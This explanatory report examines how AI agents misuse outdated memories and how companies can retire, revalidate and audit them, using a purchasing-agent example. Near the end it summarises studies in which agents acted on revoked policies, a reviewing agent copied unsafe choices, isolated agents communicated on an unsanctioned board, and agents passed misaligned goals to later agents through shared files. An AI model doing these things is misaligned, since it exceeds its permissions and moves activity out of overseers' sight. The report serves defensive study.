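Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $T_q$ is the first five results for question $q$, and the bracket is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Sorting by date left this figure unchanged at 97.4%.

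Contamination@5 misleadingly falls to zero if the software deletes the current version and returns only old ones, because the results no longer contradict each other. Murshed therefore always reports it with the share of questions for which the current version appears in the results.

To find out if contamination matters, Murshed gave the first five results to two models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, and asked them the question.

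| How the software chose the results | Current version first | Contamination@5 | Correct answers, Qwen2.5 / GLM-4.6 | Correct answers with years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% / 61.1% | 95.9% / 95.7% |
| Similarity search, then newest first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% / 67.7% | 95.7% / 94.4% |
| Match on the person or organisation, all versions kept | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% / 68.4% | 98.3% / 95.7% |
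| The same match, old versions overwritten | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% / 97.9% | 98.3% / 97.2% |

Sorting by date doubled the share of correct first results but made Qwen2.5's answers much worse. The best explanation comes from comparing the methods in the last two rows, which returned the same first result as each other for all 468 questions and differed only in the other four results. Keeping the old versions in those four lowered Qwen2.5's score by 65.6 percentage points and GLM-4.6's by 29.5.

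The software sorted the results by date but didn't show the dates to Qwen2.5, so the model received two contradictory sentences about Sagan with no indication of which was newer. Sorting by date scored 22.9 points below plain similarity search, but 13.9 points above it when Murshed reversed the order of the results. Qwen2.5 may have treated the last sentence as the newest.

Showing the year beside each statement costs almost nothing, and it solved most of the problem in this test.

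### When the newest fact isn't enough

Other experiments suggest that a model can use an old fact instead of a newer one even when told which is newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) used numbered statements from the public benchmark MemoryAgentBench. They told the model in the prompt that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced earlier ones about the same fact.

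For each of 74 questions, each model received four statements. In one version, these were the newest fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question correctly in the first version but only 44.6% in the second, while Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In every new error, the model answered with the outdated fact.

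In a separate test with 100 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved evidence grew from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the software found the newest statement every time. Both the old and new versions of the statement were already present at 64 tokens, so the drop came from adding other statements around them.

Training may account for part of this effect. The benchmark's "new" facts are invented, such as Thomas Kyd having written *The Marriage of Figaro*, while its "outdated" ones are often true. A model that answered "Pierre Beaumarchais" may have relied on its training instead of the later statement in the prompt. No model learned Supplier A's chair price in training, so an agent may be less likely to use the old price.

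Chao and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring attention in two Qwen models. Attention is the weight that a model gives to one piece of text while processing another. The models gave the older conversation little weight while reading the newer one, which suggests that they compared the two only when a question arrived. Correct answers were associated with more attention to the newer conversation, but this is a correlation from small samples of at most 20 cases per group.

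The date on a memory can also mislead an agent. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) gave four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a current record and a conflicting note from memory. For example, a calendar put a meeting in Room B and the note put it in Room A. The three larger models ignored a plain outdated note, but the largest followed the note every time when it had a later date than the calendar entry and other signs of being current.

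A one-day difference in dates was enough to cause the switch. A separate check confirmed that the larger models could read the dates correctly, and they relied on the note because its date was later. A nightly job that merges old memories could cause the same error, because a summary written in May would make a March price look newer than one from April. Each fact in a summary should therefore keep the date of the original evidence.

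In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) found dates much less helpful than Murshed did. Telling a model to use the most recent dated line in its memory raised correct answers only from 62.9% to 65.4%. Removing outdated facts before the search gave 84.2% correct answers. Their two models were small, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, which may explain why the instruction helped so little. A company should test dated entries with its own model before relying on them.

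### When memory does worse than no memory

An agent with outdated memories can perform worse than one with none. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that learns which tool works for each kind of task. Partway through, the right tool changed without warning. Afterwards, an agent that kept every memory succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. In a version that worked on real files, the figures were 20.3% and 29.8%.

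Zhou and colleagues express this loss as a share of what the agent would have achieved without memory. If $S_0$ is the success rate without memory and $S_m$ the rate with it, the pollution index is

$$\text{MPI} = \frac{S_0 - S_m}{S_0}$$

A positive value means that memory did harm. Here it was about 0.32, so the agent lost almost a third of its successes because of outdated memories. In a third test, on changed user preferences, the success rate fell from 83.7% without memory to 13.8% with it.

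A fixed program, not a language model, carried out the tasks in all three tests. Such a program follows its memory by rule, whereas a language model may ignore an old entry or detect a conflict. The results show that memory can do more harm than good, but they don't measure how often this would happen to a company's agent.

The paper's own analysis gives a way to judge. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the software retrieves an outdated entry, $\eta$ the probability that the model follows it, and $b$ the gain in accuracy from the entries that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good if

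$$\xi\eta > b$$

In Deng and Sinchaisri's test of a 7-billion-parameter language model, 154 of 240 prompts contained an outdated value, so $\xi$ was 0.64. The model repeated that value in 45 of the 154 answers, so $\eta$ was about 0.29. The product is 0.19, so the agent would be better off without memories if correct ones added less than 19 percentage points. The gain is probably larger for a purchasing agent that relies on memory to know about bans and broken portals, but it could easily be smaller just after a reorganisation, when many entries become wrong at once.

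The simulation also tested last-write-wins, a common method that replaces an old entry whenever a new one arrives on the same subject. After the reversal it did no better than keeping everything, because in this test it stored only successes, and an agent that keeps using the wrong tool has none to store. The portal workaround could fail in the same way if Supplier B stopped accepting emailed forms, because an agent that recorded only what worked would never write anything to replace the old entry.

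TEPA, the system that Zhou and colleagues propose, counts failures too. It estimates how reliable an entry is from its $s$ successes and $f$ failures:

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The software revokes an entry when $q$ falls below 0.3. This rule alone would be slow, since an entry with ten successes would need 25 failures before its $q$ fell that far. A second rule therefore revokes the entry if fewer than about a third of recent results were successes. With both rules, the agent succeeded in 95.0% of tasks after the reversal and failed only the first few attempts.

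Last-write-wins does very well when new facts arrive as plain statements. In a test where a language model wrote the answers, it scored 89.0% on the same kind of MemoryAgentBench questions that Poikarayil and colleagues used. TEPA scored the same, while keeping everything scored 58.3%. Ordinary software can do much of the work of picking the current fact before the model sees anything. The result also changes what the benchmark seems to measure. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) examines how much of the benchmark can be solved by always trusting the last statement, and cautions that a low score doesn't prove an agent can't forget.

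### Recognising two versions of one fact

To replace an old entry, the software must recognise that a new one describes the same fact. It usually does this by giving each fact a key, such as "Supplier A, office chair, price". Deng and Sinchaisri tested this with invented messages about people and projects, in which 80% of the facts changed at least once. Without keys, 70.3% of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value, but none did with correct keys.

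The high rate of change makes the problem look worse than it would be in most offices. Deng and Sinchaisri also estimated results for a store in which 70% of facts never change. The share of prompts containing the current value, with no outdated value and no fact about somebody else with the same name, would be 60.3% without keys and 87.7% with them.

Software can assign the wrong key in two ways. It can give two versions of a fact different keys, so both stay in use. When this happened to 20% of updates, 37.0% of prompts contained an outdated value. It can also give two different facts the same key, so the newer one replaces the other. For example, a new price for desks could remove the correct price for chairs. At a 20% error rate, 22.5% of questions lost their current answer, and nothing in the prompt would show the loss.

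Language models made more of these silent errors than a simple rule did. The rule failed to assign 245 keys but never assigned a wrong one. Four models missed only 5 to 25 keys each but filed 13 to 93 messages under the wrong fact. As a result, the rule produced clean prompts 78.1% of the time, compared with 56.0–64.4% for the models. Vinayaka similarly found that wrongly dropping current facts does more damage than wrongly keeping old ones.

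The rule worked because the researchers had given it a list of the possible facts. On 32 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations with no such list, the best method gave both versions the same key in only 6.2% of cases. A purchasing agent is closer to the easier test because the company can list its suppliers, products and roles in advance.

Shortened names can still make it harder to find the current version of a fact. In Murshed's test, a common method that treats similar sentences as the same fact put the current version first for 85.9% of questions when every statement used a full name. This fell to 51.3% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". The rate for matching exact names fell from 97.2% to 16.9%. The purchasing agent could avoid this problem by recording the staff or supplier number with each entry.

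Some products detect that a fact has changed but don't use that information. In a smaller test on 150 facts, Graphiti, an open-source memory library, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid. Its default search didn't use those marks, and it ranked the current version first for only 34.7% of questions. When Murshed made the search use them, that figure rose to 83.3%, and correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. Mem0 version 0.1.118 compared new memories with existing ones, but version 2.0.11 no longer did. A company can't assume that its memory software removes old facts because the documentation describes this or an earlier version did it, and it should test again after each upgrade.

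### Testing an agent with known changes

The company can use its own records to run a similar test on the purchasing agent. Last year's price lists, staff moves and policy changes show what was true and when. The software can load the old and new versions into a copy of the memory store and then give the agent ordinary requests. The measures in the table detect failures at different points.

| Measure | What it would catch | Where it can mislead |
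|---|---|---|
| Outdated version first | The March chair price ranks above September's | Ignores the other results that the model reads |
| Contamination@5 | Both prices are among the first five results | Falls to zero if the September price is missing |
| Stale exposure | The March price appears anywhere in the prompt | The model may still choose correctly |
| Stale reliance | The agent places an order at the March price | Doesn't show if the agent would have done better without memory |
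| Pollution index | The agent gets more orders wrong than it would with an empty store | Can hide a few costly errors behind many small successes |

For a company that cares about orders, stale reliance is the most important of these measures, and the others help find its cause. Hu and Ramachandran define stale reliance as the probability that the agent's action uses the outdated value. Software can check this without a model as judge by comparing the price or approver on the draft order with the old entry.

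Written answers need more careful grading rules. The grading prompt in *PACMI* (2026) counts a stale memory as reused only if the answer relies on it as though it were current, so an answer can mention an old price as a contrast or as part of the price history without failing. The prompt also gives a separate mark for correcting a false premise in the question. Both rules would suit the purchasing agent.

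At least a third of the test requests should assume out-of-date information, as in "order 40 more chairs at £110" or "get Hallam to sign this". Models did worst on that kind of question, and an agent that passes only the direct questions could still send the order to Hallam.

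## Retiring memories after an organisational or technical change

A company usually learns of a change before its agent does. Human resources knows weeks ahead that a manager is leaving, and the finance department decides when to lower a spending limit. An agent that has to infer these changes from passing remarks will often miss them, so the company should retire the affected memory entries itself when it makes the change.

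### Changes that should start a review

| Change | Who or what records it first | Entries to look for |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | Policy register | Rules and figures from the old version |
| Reorganisation | Staff directory | Entries that name a team or role, and goals whose owner's job has gone |
| Departure | Staff directory | Entries that name the person, and entries the person owned |
| Changed permissions | Access-control system | Entries about what the agent or a user may do |
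| Replaced software | IT change log or supplier's notice | Workarounds, procedures and saved fixes |
| New model | The team that deploys it | Workarounds for the old model's mistakes |

A departure can affect entries that don't mention the person who left. If the head of operations left, nobody would be responsible for renewing or dropping the packaging goal. Recording the owner as a role helps, because the next head of operations inherits the goal and only has to confirm it.

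When somebody loses a permission, the ordering system should refuse the action whatever the agent remembers. Correcting the agent's memory then only prevents some failed attempts.

A new model may use stored facts differently, even though the facts are as true as before. Wu (2026), in *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory*, studied agents that save a fix when a server rejects a request, so that similar requests succeed the first time. Given identical fixes, Claude Haiku 4.5 always applied them on the first attempt, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in at most 11% of cases. Sonnet refused fixes that added fields missing from the original request. A company that changes models should therefore repeat its tests for stale entries. If it also changes the model that computes embeddings, it has to recompute them all, because distances between embeddings from different models are meaningless.

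### Finding and blocking the affected entries

1. Record what changed, when it takes effect and which authoritative source holds the new state.
2. Pause any costly action that depends on the change, such as sending orders for approval.
3. Search the store for entries that mention the old state, came from its source or belonged to its owner.
4. Trace what depends on those entries, including summaries, cached answers and drafts in open sessions.
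5. Keep, replace or revoke each entry, or mark its value as unknown.
6. Make the software withhold revoked and unknown entries from the agent, then test it with an ordinary request.

Rolling the whole store back to an earlier snapshot wouldn't help, because the old entries were correct when the software saved them.

Staff and supplier numbers make the search in step 3 much more reliable. Where entries lack them, looser matching can recover many shortened names. In Murshed's test, a matcher that compared three-letter sequences put the current fact first for 71.4% of questions when it merged facts as they arrived, far more than exact matching did. That rose to 83.1% when it matched names in the question instead. For a one-off clean-up, the search can include doubtful matches, since a person will review the results before anything changes.

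Correcting the memory store doesn't change what the agent has already read in an open session, so the software has to restart the session or add the new rule to the agent's next input.

The agent shouldn't decide which memories to retire. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, a design guide from October 2026, lets an agent request the removal of an entry but leaves the decision to a separate policy layer. The memory service then deletes the entry and its derived copies and checks that the deletion worked. If it didn't, the service tries again, leaves a marker in the entry's place and alerts somebody.

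### Three changes on one day

Suppose that on Monday 16 March 2026, while order 4471 is still open, M. Hallam leaves the company, the limit for a single approver falls from £5,000 to £2,000, and Supplier B replaces its portal. The store holds the eight entries in their original wording.

| Entry | Effect of the changes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Working notes | Indirect: still true, but the order needs a different approval route | Keep the notes and work out the route again |
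| Quoted price | None | Keep |
| Approval rule | Direct: the limit is now £2,000 | Revoke and replace |
| Approver's name | Direct: Hallam has left, and the directory doesn't yet name a successor | Revoke, and mark the approver as unknown |
| Portal workaround | Direct: it describes the old portal | Revoke, and try an attachment on the new portal |
| Table preference | None | Keep |
| Packaging goal | None | Keep |
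| Supplier ban | None | Keep |

At Supplier A's price, the 40 chairs cost £4,400. One signature was enough to approve that amount on Friday but not on Monday. Neither Hallam nor the limit appears in the working notes, so a text search for either would miss the notes.

Derived copies are harder to find. Suppose the nightly job had merged several entries into the summary "M. Hallam can approve the office chairs alone". That summary depends on the price, the approval rule and the approver's name, but a search for "£5,000" wouldn't find it. If the summary lists the identifiers of its source entries, the software can find it from any of them.

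A company that stored pointers to the policy and the directory would have much less to do. It would delete any saved copy of Hallam's name and test the portal. The agent would read the new limit with its next order.

### Dating facts instead of deleting them

Graphiti and Zep, the memory system that runs on it, keep old facts and record when they stopped being true. Murshed describes Zep's method as bi-temporal, meaning it uses one timeline for when a fact was true and another for when the software recorded it.

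The difference matters if news arrives late. Suppose nobody tells the memory software about the new limit until Wednesday 18 March.

| Rule | Held from | Held until | Start recorded | End recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver under £5,000 | 12 January | 16 March | 12 January | 18 March |
| One approver under £2,000 | 16 March | No end date | 18 March | No end date |

If the agent sent a £4,400 order to one approver on 17 March, the "held" dates show that the order broke the policy. The "recorded" dates show that the agent had only the old rule at the time, so the company should fix the delay in notifying the agent, not the model.

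To choose a rule for an action at time $t$, the software selects entries for which

$$t_{\text{held from}} \le t < t_{\text{held until}}$$

The finance department can enter both dates in advance. If it announces the new limit on 2 March, the software can store it immediately and start using it on 16 March. Staff can also restore a wrongly retired entry by removing its end date. But the dates help only if every search applies them, and Murshed found that Graphiti's default search ignored the marks Graphiti puts on invalid entries.

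### Deciding when news arrives

CUPMEM, the prototype from Chao and colleagues, decides what to do with old entries as soon as new information arrives. It sorts memories into ten areas of a person's life, such as health or transport, and divides each area into slots. Some slots, such as the current way of commuting, normally have one value, while others can have several.

When a user mentions a broken leg, the software extracts the change and gathers older entries that the injury might affect. It searches the slots the remark directly concerns, the slots a language model predicts it could affect, and a limited selection from the rest of the store. It can therefore find a cycling habit filed under transport even though the injury is filed under health. A language model then decides whether to keep each entry, retire it as stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. It can retire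 an entry only based on later evidence.

"Unknown" is the right result for Hallam's job until the company appoints a successor. Without an "unknown" value, the software would have to keep the old name or leave the slot empty, and an agent that finds an empty slot may take the name from an old email. CUPMEM also checks whether each request assumes something that is no longer true.

CUPMEM's 68.0% on the STALE benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, hides large differences between kinds of question.

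| Question | Changes to the same fact | Changes that affect another fact |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the old fact | 91% | 89% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 78% | 75% |
| Ordinary request that mentions neither fact | 32% | 43% |

The low scores in the last row matter most for a purchasing agent, because employees will usually just ask for chairs. Without a memory system, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% on those requests. CUPMEM may score low partly because an ordinary request contains no false assumption for it to catch. Strict grading may explain a little more, since in a check on answers from two other models, the automatic judge failed about one in six of the ordinary answers that people had accepted.

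The underlying model probably matters too. *TRACE* reports that CUPMEM, running on a Qwen model, scored 80.6% overall and 75% on ordinary requests in a test on a small set of changes that affected another fact. One group of 20 scenarios used 2.13 million tokens, or about 106,000 per scenario. That would be expensive for every supplier email, but reasonable for a few change notices a month. A company would also have to replace CUPMEM's personal slots with its own, such as the approver for each department.

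### Tracing what depends on a change

*PACMI* (Provenance-Aware Cascading Memory Invalidation) describes a system that stores explicit links between memories. A "supports" link connects a fact to a conclusion based on it, and a "used-by" link connects that conclusion to a decision. When new evidence replaces a fact, the software follows these links and gives each entry one of four states:

- Active: the entry is still valid.
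- Superseded: newer evidence has replaced it.
- Needs verification: it rests on something that has changed.
- Historical only: it remains as a record of the past.

In the purchasing example, the £5,000 rule would become superseded. The conclusion that order 4471 needs one approver would need verification, and an earlier decision to ask Hallam alone would become historical. The supplier ban would stay active because it has no link to the rule. A system that retired entries because they resembled the old rule could remove the ban by mistake.

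PACMI's benchmark has 100 cases, each with six memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions. Its system answered 99% of the 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative, an adaptation of A-mem. The whole difference came from questions containing an outdated assumption, where the scores were 97% and 71%. A method that rewrote old memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it had overwritten the information needed to answer them.

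These results are weaker evidence for dependency tracing than the overall score suggests. Without it, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0574). Removing the check for false assumptions did more damage, lowering accuracy to 83%. Each case had only seven items and the model could see five of them, so it could often work out the consequences itself. A large memory store would be a harder test.

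The researchers also supplied the links by hand, so the test skipped the hardest part, which is finding them. A company can record some links automatically, since the software that writes a summary can log which entries it used. A person or a model still has to identify links between facts that were written separately. PACMI's check for false assumptions also added one model call per question, or 300 in the test. Processing the new evidence took another 100 calls, for a total of 400. The methods with the next-highest totals used 100.

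When a question is about the present, PACMI ranks outdated entries lower but doesn't exclude them. On average, 34% of the entries it retrieved for such questions were outdated or affected by the change. That may be acceptable for restaurant recommendations, but an agent shouldn't receive a superseded spending limit at all.

Version numbers can remove much of the guesswork about which memories a technical change has made outdated. In Wu's system, each saved fix lists the server data tables it depends on and their versions. Every response from the server includes the current versions, so the agent's software can remove a fix when one of its tables has changed. The added information makes responses about 15% larger.

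A table can contain many unrelated rows, so the server also reports which rows changed and which others depend on them. When the software removed every fix that relied on a changed table, first-attempt success after the change fell to 0% on five of seven models. Removing only the fixes for changed rows kept the other fixes.

Wu's server traces dependencies before loading new data, because a link can disappear along with the old row. It also makes sense for the purchasing agent to trace what depends on the £5,000 rule before deleting it. The company can add version numbers to its own policy register and staff directory, even if Supplier B never publishes them for its portal.

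### Agents that followed revoked policies

Marking an entry as revoked doesn't necessarily stop an agent from acting on it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this in Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee. They gave each system an old policy that permitted a harmful action and a newer one that prohibited it. An agent then asked an ordinary question, received the search results and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

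Eight of the nine scenarios involved workplace policies, such as how many reviewers must approve a software release or whether customer data may go to outside vendors. The ninth involved a stored instruction to grant access. The agents used nine models from six vendors, with ten trials for each combination of model and scenario. They saw only the text of each result, with no date or mark showing that it had been revoked.

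In the main test, Shen and colleagues stored the old policy already marked as revoked, where the system allowed it. Graphiti and one configuration of Mem0 still returned the old policy in every scenario, and ranked it above the new one. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Prompt telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
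| Check that blocks unsafe choices afterwards | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes revoked entries before the agent reads them | 0% |

The prompt did little because nothing in the agent's input showed which policy was superseded. The check on the agent's choices did better, but it relied on the text of the revoked policies, which might not be available in a real system. The experiment didn't test showing the model a date or a revoked mark, so that simpler remedy might still work.

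Results varied widely around the average. The unsafe rate was 15% for Grok-4-Fast and 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more capable models weren't consistently safer. On the policy closest to the purchasing rule, which let one reviewer approve a software release, agents followed the revoked version in 77.8% of trials. They never deleted audit logs, even though a revoked policy allowed it. Shen and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves, and the old policies often used more absolute wording, which may have helped them rank first.

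The abstract's claim that no system enforces revocation by default is too broad. Mem0 normally hides expired entries, though this protection depends on a single setting. Its unsafe rate was zero with the setting on and 42.1% when the researchers turned it off. LangMem and Cognee returned no revoked policy in the main test because they had deleted it.

### When nobody recorded the revocation

The filter works by reading a status field. If $R$ is the set of search results and $\rho(r)$ is 1 for a revoked entry and 0 otherwise, the agent receives

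$$\{\, r \in R : \rho(r) = 0 \,\}$$

An entry that the system never assessed also has a status of 0, so the filter lets it through.

This happened often when Shen and colleagues gave the systems ordinary text saying that one policy replaced another. Mem0, LangMem and Cognee stored both policies but did not record the revocation in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded it in four and Zep in six. Zep also didn't expose the status to applications, so they couldn't filter by it. Agents took the unsafe action in 364 of 810 trials on Zep, compared with 81 on Graphiti and 44 on Cognee. Some models may have noticed the replacement in the text itself.

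The researchers built a guard for these cases. It first removes entries that the system has marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs of entries about the same subject that appear to contradict each other, and withholds the older one. To compare subjects, it takes the main words in each text, $W(x)$ and $W(y)$, and calculates

$$\frac{|W(x) \cap W(y)|}{\min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|)}$$

Two entries conflict if this figure is at least 0.45 and their texts contain opposite terms, different numbers or a different count of negative words.

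When an early version of the guard couldn't determine which policy was older, it relied on the order of the search results, which are sorted by relevance rather than age. On a system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. If the revised guard can't determine which entry is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

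The revised version stopped every unsafe action on Mem0, where the ordinary filter had let through 5 of 810 in one configuration and 24 in the other. On Zep, it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315. Results were slightly worse on Graphiti and Cognee. Across all the systems, it withheld 22 of 132 current facts.

The purchasing agent could easily have the same fault. "Supplier A quotes £110 per office chair" and "Supplier A quotes £240 per office desk" share most of their main words and contain different numbers. The guard would treat them as a conflict and withhold the older quote, although both are correct. Comparing only entries with the same product number would avoid this.

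### When the agent records its own decision

Removing a revoked rule doesn't remove the decisions an agent based on it. Shen and colleagues let agents on Graphiti save their unsafe decisions, then gave related tasks to new agents with the filter for revoked policies switched on. When the software wrote each decision directly into the store, the new agents acted unsafely in 71.6% of cases on the first task and 83.1% on the third. The filter had removed the old policy, but the saved decisions looked like current facts.

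Graphiti's usual writing process limited the problem by storing only 43 of 358 decisions and marking 21 of those as superseded. But 19 of the 22 that remained active led to another unsafe action on the next task. For the purchasing agent, "Order 4471 went to one approver because it was under £5,000" belongs in the action record, which the agent can't read. If the agent needs a copy, the software should link it to the approval rule and retire both together.

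A second agent isn't an independent check if it reads the same store as the first. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, a reviewing agent made the same choice in 96.3% of cases. It still agreed in 81.7% of cases when there was no saved decision to read. Applying the filter to every agent's search reduced unsafe choices to zero. An agent that reviews purchases should therefore read the policy register itself.

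The experiments took about 49,000 model calls and cost $79 in total, so a company could afford to run similar ones on its own old policies.

### Checking an entry at the moment of use

Revalidation works even if nobody recorded a revocation, because the software checks the authoritative source for the current value. Microsoft gives the example of a manager who said a project would finish on 15 December. The date in the project system later changed to 18 November, so an agent should read the date there instead of repeating the manager's remark. If the source is unavailable, Microsoft allows the agent to use the stored value only where company policy permits, and only with the value's source and date. If the purchasing agent can't check a spending limit, it should stop and ask.

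Each fact that GitHub Copilot stores refers to specific lines of code, and the agent checks the current version of those lines before relying on the fact. If the code contradicts the fact, the agent is supposed to save a correction. GitHub chose this over regular central clean-ups, which would have been complex and expensive and would still have left the agent to resolve differences when it read the facts. Different branches of a project can also contain different code, so a fact may be current in one branch and wrong in another.

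GitHub says that the check added "no significant latency" in its tests, but gives no timings. It also planted false memories with bad references and reports that agents caught them in every test case, but doesn't say how many cases it ran. Developers accepted 90% of the agent's proposed code changes with memory and 83% without it, but that comparison measures the effect of memory as a whole, not of the check alone. Copilot's check relies on an instruction that the model could skip, so for a purchase, ordinary software should do the lookup.

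Checking a memory against its source might take a second for the policy register or staff directory, a day for a new quote, and longer for an answer from the legal department. At 50 orders a week, the agent would read the approval limit 2,600 times a year to catch a change that may happen once, but one wrongly approved order could easily cost more than all those lookups. Checking the ban on Supplier C with a lawyer before every order would be impractical, so the agent should rely on the stored ban and the legal department should report any change.

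Version numbers can reduce the work further, because the software only has to check whether the policy has changed since it last read it. This check should come just before the agent sends the order, since a limit that was correct in the morning may have changed by the afternoon. The ordering system can also reject any order that carries an old policy version, in case the policy changes after the check.

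## Auditing retained memory, including stored objectives

Somebody has to list what the agent has stored and ask whether it should still keep each item, in order to find entries that nobody knew about and goals that can't be checked against a directory or register. Checking the spending limit just before an order protects only that order, and a change notice covers only a change that somebody reported, so neither finds these items.

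### Listing every place where state survives

An audit begins with a list of the places where the agent keeps information, because a search of the long-term store misses anything kept elsewhere. Ding and colleagues include open tasks, permissions, credentials, state shared with other agents, and triggers (stored conditions for acting unprompted). They treat payments, messages and other effects on outside systems separately because the agent no longer controls them. They still want each effect to be traceable to the stored entry that led to it.

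According to *Memorix* (2026), coding agents also depend on instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, and on data left from earlier runs, such as file snapshots and tool outputs. The software loads an instruction file before the agent starts work, and that file can import others. A file in a subfolder takes effect only when the agent opens something in that folder, so an auditor who reads only the top-level file could easily miss a rule.

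For the purchasing agent, the list might look like this:

| Place | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term store | The supplier ban | Every entry, including summaries and revoked entries |
| Instruction files | "Always compare three quotes" | Imported files and files in subfolders |
| Leftover files | A draft order at £110 a chair | Whether the agent can reopen them |
| Task queue and schedules | A weekly search for cheaper boxes | Who set up the task, and whether it is still open |
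| Credentials | A login for Supplier B's old portal | Whether anybody still authorises the access |
| Shared boards and other agents' stores | A stock agent's note that Hallam approves chairs | Who can write there, and which agents read it |
| Outside systems | A standing order for thinner boxes | Which entry led to it |

Declared memory stores may not contain everything that agents retain. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board in July 2026. Lin and colleagues describe experiments by Das and colleagues in which system prompts gave agents misaligned goals. The agents could save those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one that used a different model. When the memory tool was switched off, some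 agents passed the goals on through shared files.

The auditor should therefore ask the IT department where the agent's account can write, and compare that list with logs of where it did write. A simple test may find some stores that this comparison misses. The auditor tells the agent a harmless invented fact, such as that the sample room's spare key is in a blue tin, then disconnects the long-term store and asks about the key in a new session. If the agent knows the answer, it has another store. If it doesn't, it may still have another store but not have saved this fact there.

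A list of current contents also leaves out their history. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions, points out that users who view a memory store see what it holds at that moment, but not what the software discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. The study also examines whether a design's memory routines ran at all. The company should check its nightly job in the same way, since an expiry date has no effect if the job that reads it is failing.

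### Fields that each entry needs

| Field | What it records | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The person, document or system that supplied the content | A supplier's claim can pass for company policy |
| Writer | The person or software that saved the entry | Nobody can find the other entries from a faulty summariser |
| Owner | The role that can confirm, change or end it | A goal outlives everybody who wanted it |
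| Scope | The users, projects and tasks it applies to | One buyer's preference affects every order |
| Date | When the content was true, and when the software saved it | A summary from May makes a March price look new |
| Expiry | The date or event that ends it | The entry stays in use indefinitely |
| Last use | The last task in which the agent received it | Nobody knows which entries affect current work |

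For the chair price, the source is the supplier's email and the writer is the software that extracted the price.

Ding and colleagues define a state record with eight parts:

$$s = \langle v, a, c, m, p, r, k, \tau \rangle$$

A memory entry has eight parts, but most memory systems explicitly store only the content ($v$). The other parts are the authority that lets the entry influence an action ($a$), its scope ($c$), whether anyone may revise it ($m$), its provenance ($p$), a link to the decisions it influenced ($r$), its kind ($k$) and a timestamp ($\tau$). The link to decisions is more useful than a last-use date, because an auditor who finds a wrong entry can go straight to the orders it affected. The company's action record supplies this link by listing the entries that influenced each order.

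Software can find blank fields across the whole store in minutes. Lin and colleagues set a stricter condition for provenance, which every entry $m$ in the memory $M_t$ has to meet:

$$\forall m \in M_t:\ \text{Queryable}(m) \wedge \text{LineageComplete}(m)$$

Each memory entry must have a provenance record that an authorised auditor can look up and follow back through every summary and merge to the event that created the entry.

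Even a complete trail doesn't show that an entry represents its source accurately. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proposes comparing an entry first with the passages its writer cited and then with a wider search of the earlier history. An entry that passes only the second comparison is sound but has incomplete citations, so the auditor should keep it and repair them. An entry that fails both may still be true, because the wider search doesn't cover everything. The auditor should also compare how certain the wording is in the entry and in its source. In an experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, claims in stored notes were sometimes worded with more certainty than the user had expressed, and agents relied on the claims less once the researchers edited the notes.

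### Recognising a stored objective

An entry can give the agent something to pursue without being phrased as a goal:

- "The company is reducing its packaging costs" looks like a fact.
- "The head of operations likes suppliers that use lighter boxes" looks like a preference.
- "Asking for unbranded boxes saved 8% last time" looks like a record of an event.

Each of these entries could lead the agent to choose cheaper boxes when an employee asked only for chairs. A search for words such as "cut", "aim" and "target" would find none of them. A better test is whether an entry gives the agent a reason to prefer one outcome on a subject the request doesn't mention. Checking the task queue and the action record also helps, because an action that nobody requested usually results from an objective.

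*Work Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a user's goals and preferences apart from another person's judgements, commitments and authorisation. Suppose the head of operations thinks boxes cost too much (a judgement), wants to spend less on them (a goal), has promised the board a 10% saving (a commitment) and has allowed the agent to change box types (an authorisation). If the software condenses these into "Operations wants cheaper boxes", the agent can't tell whether it has permission to change anything.

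An old objective may still be valid. *Work Agents* describes open responsibilities, meaning work that remains due even when no agent is running. For example, the reporting deadline for a half-finished task has to remain in force while the agent is paused. The auditor therefore needs to ask who set each objective, on what authority, what counts as done, when it expires and which limits apply.

### The packaging goal in September

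Suppose an auditor examines the store on 14 September 2026 and finds the packaging goal in its original wording: "Cut packaging costs 10% by 30 June." Its expiry field is blank, so the nightly job has never removed it.

| Question | What the entry contains | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it? | Head of operations, 12 January 2026 | The head of operations confirms this |
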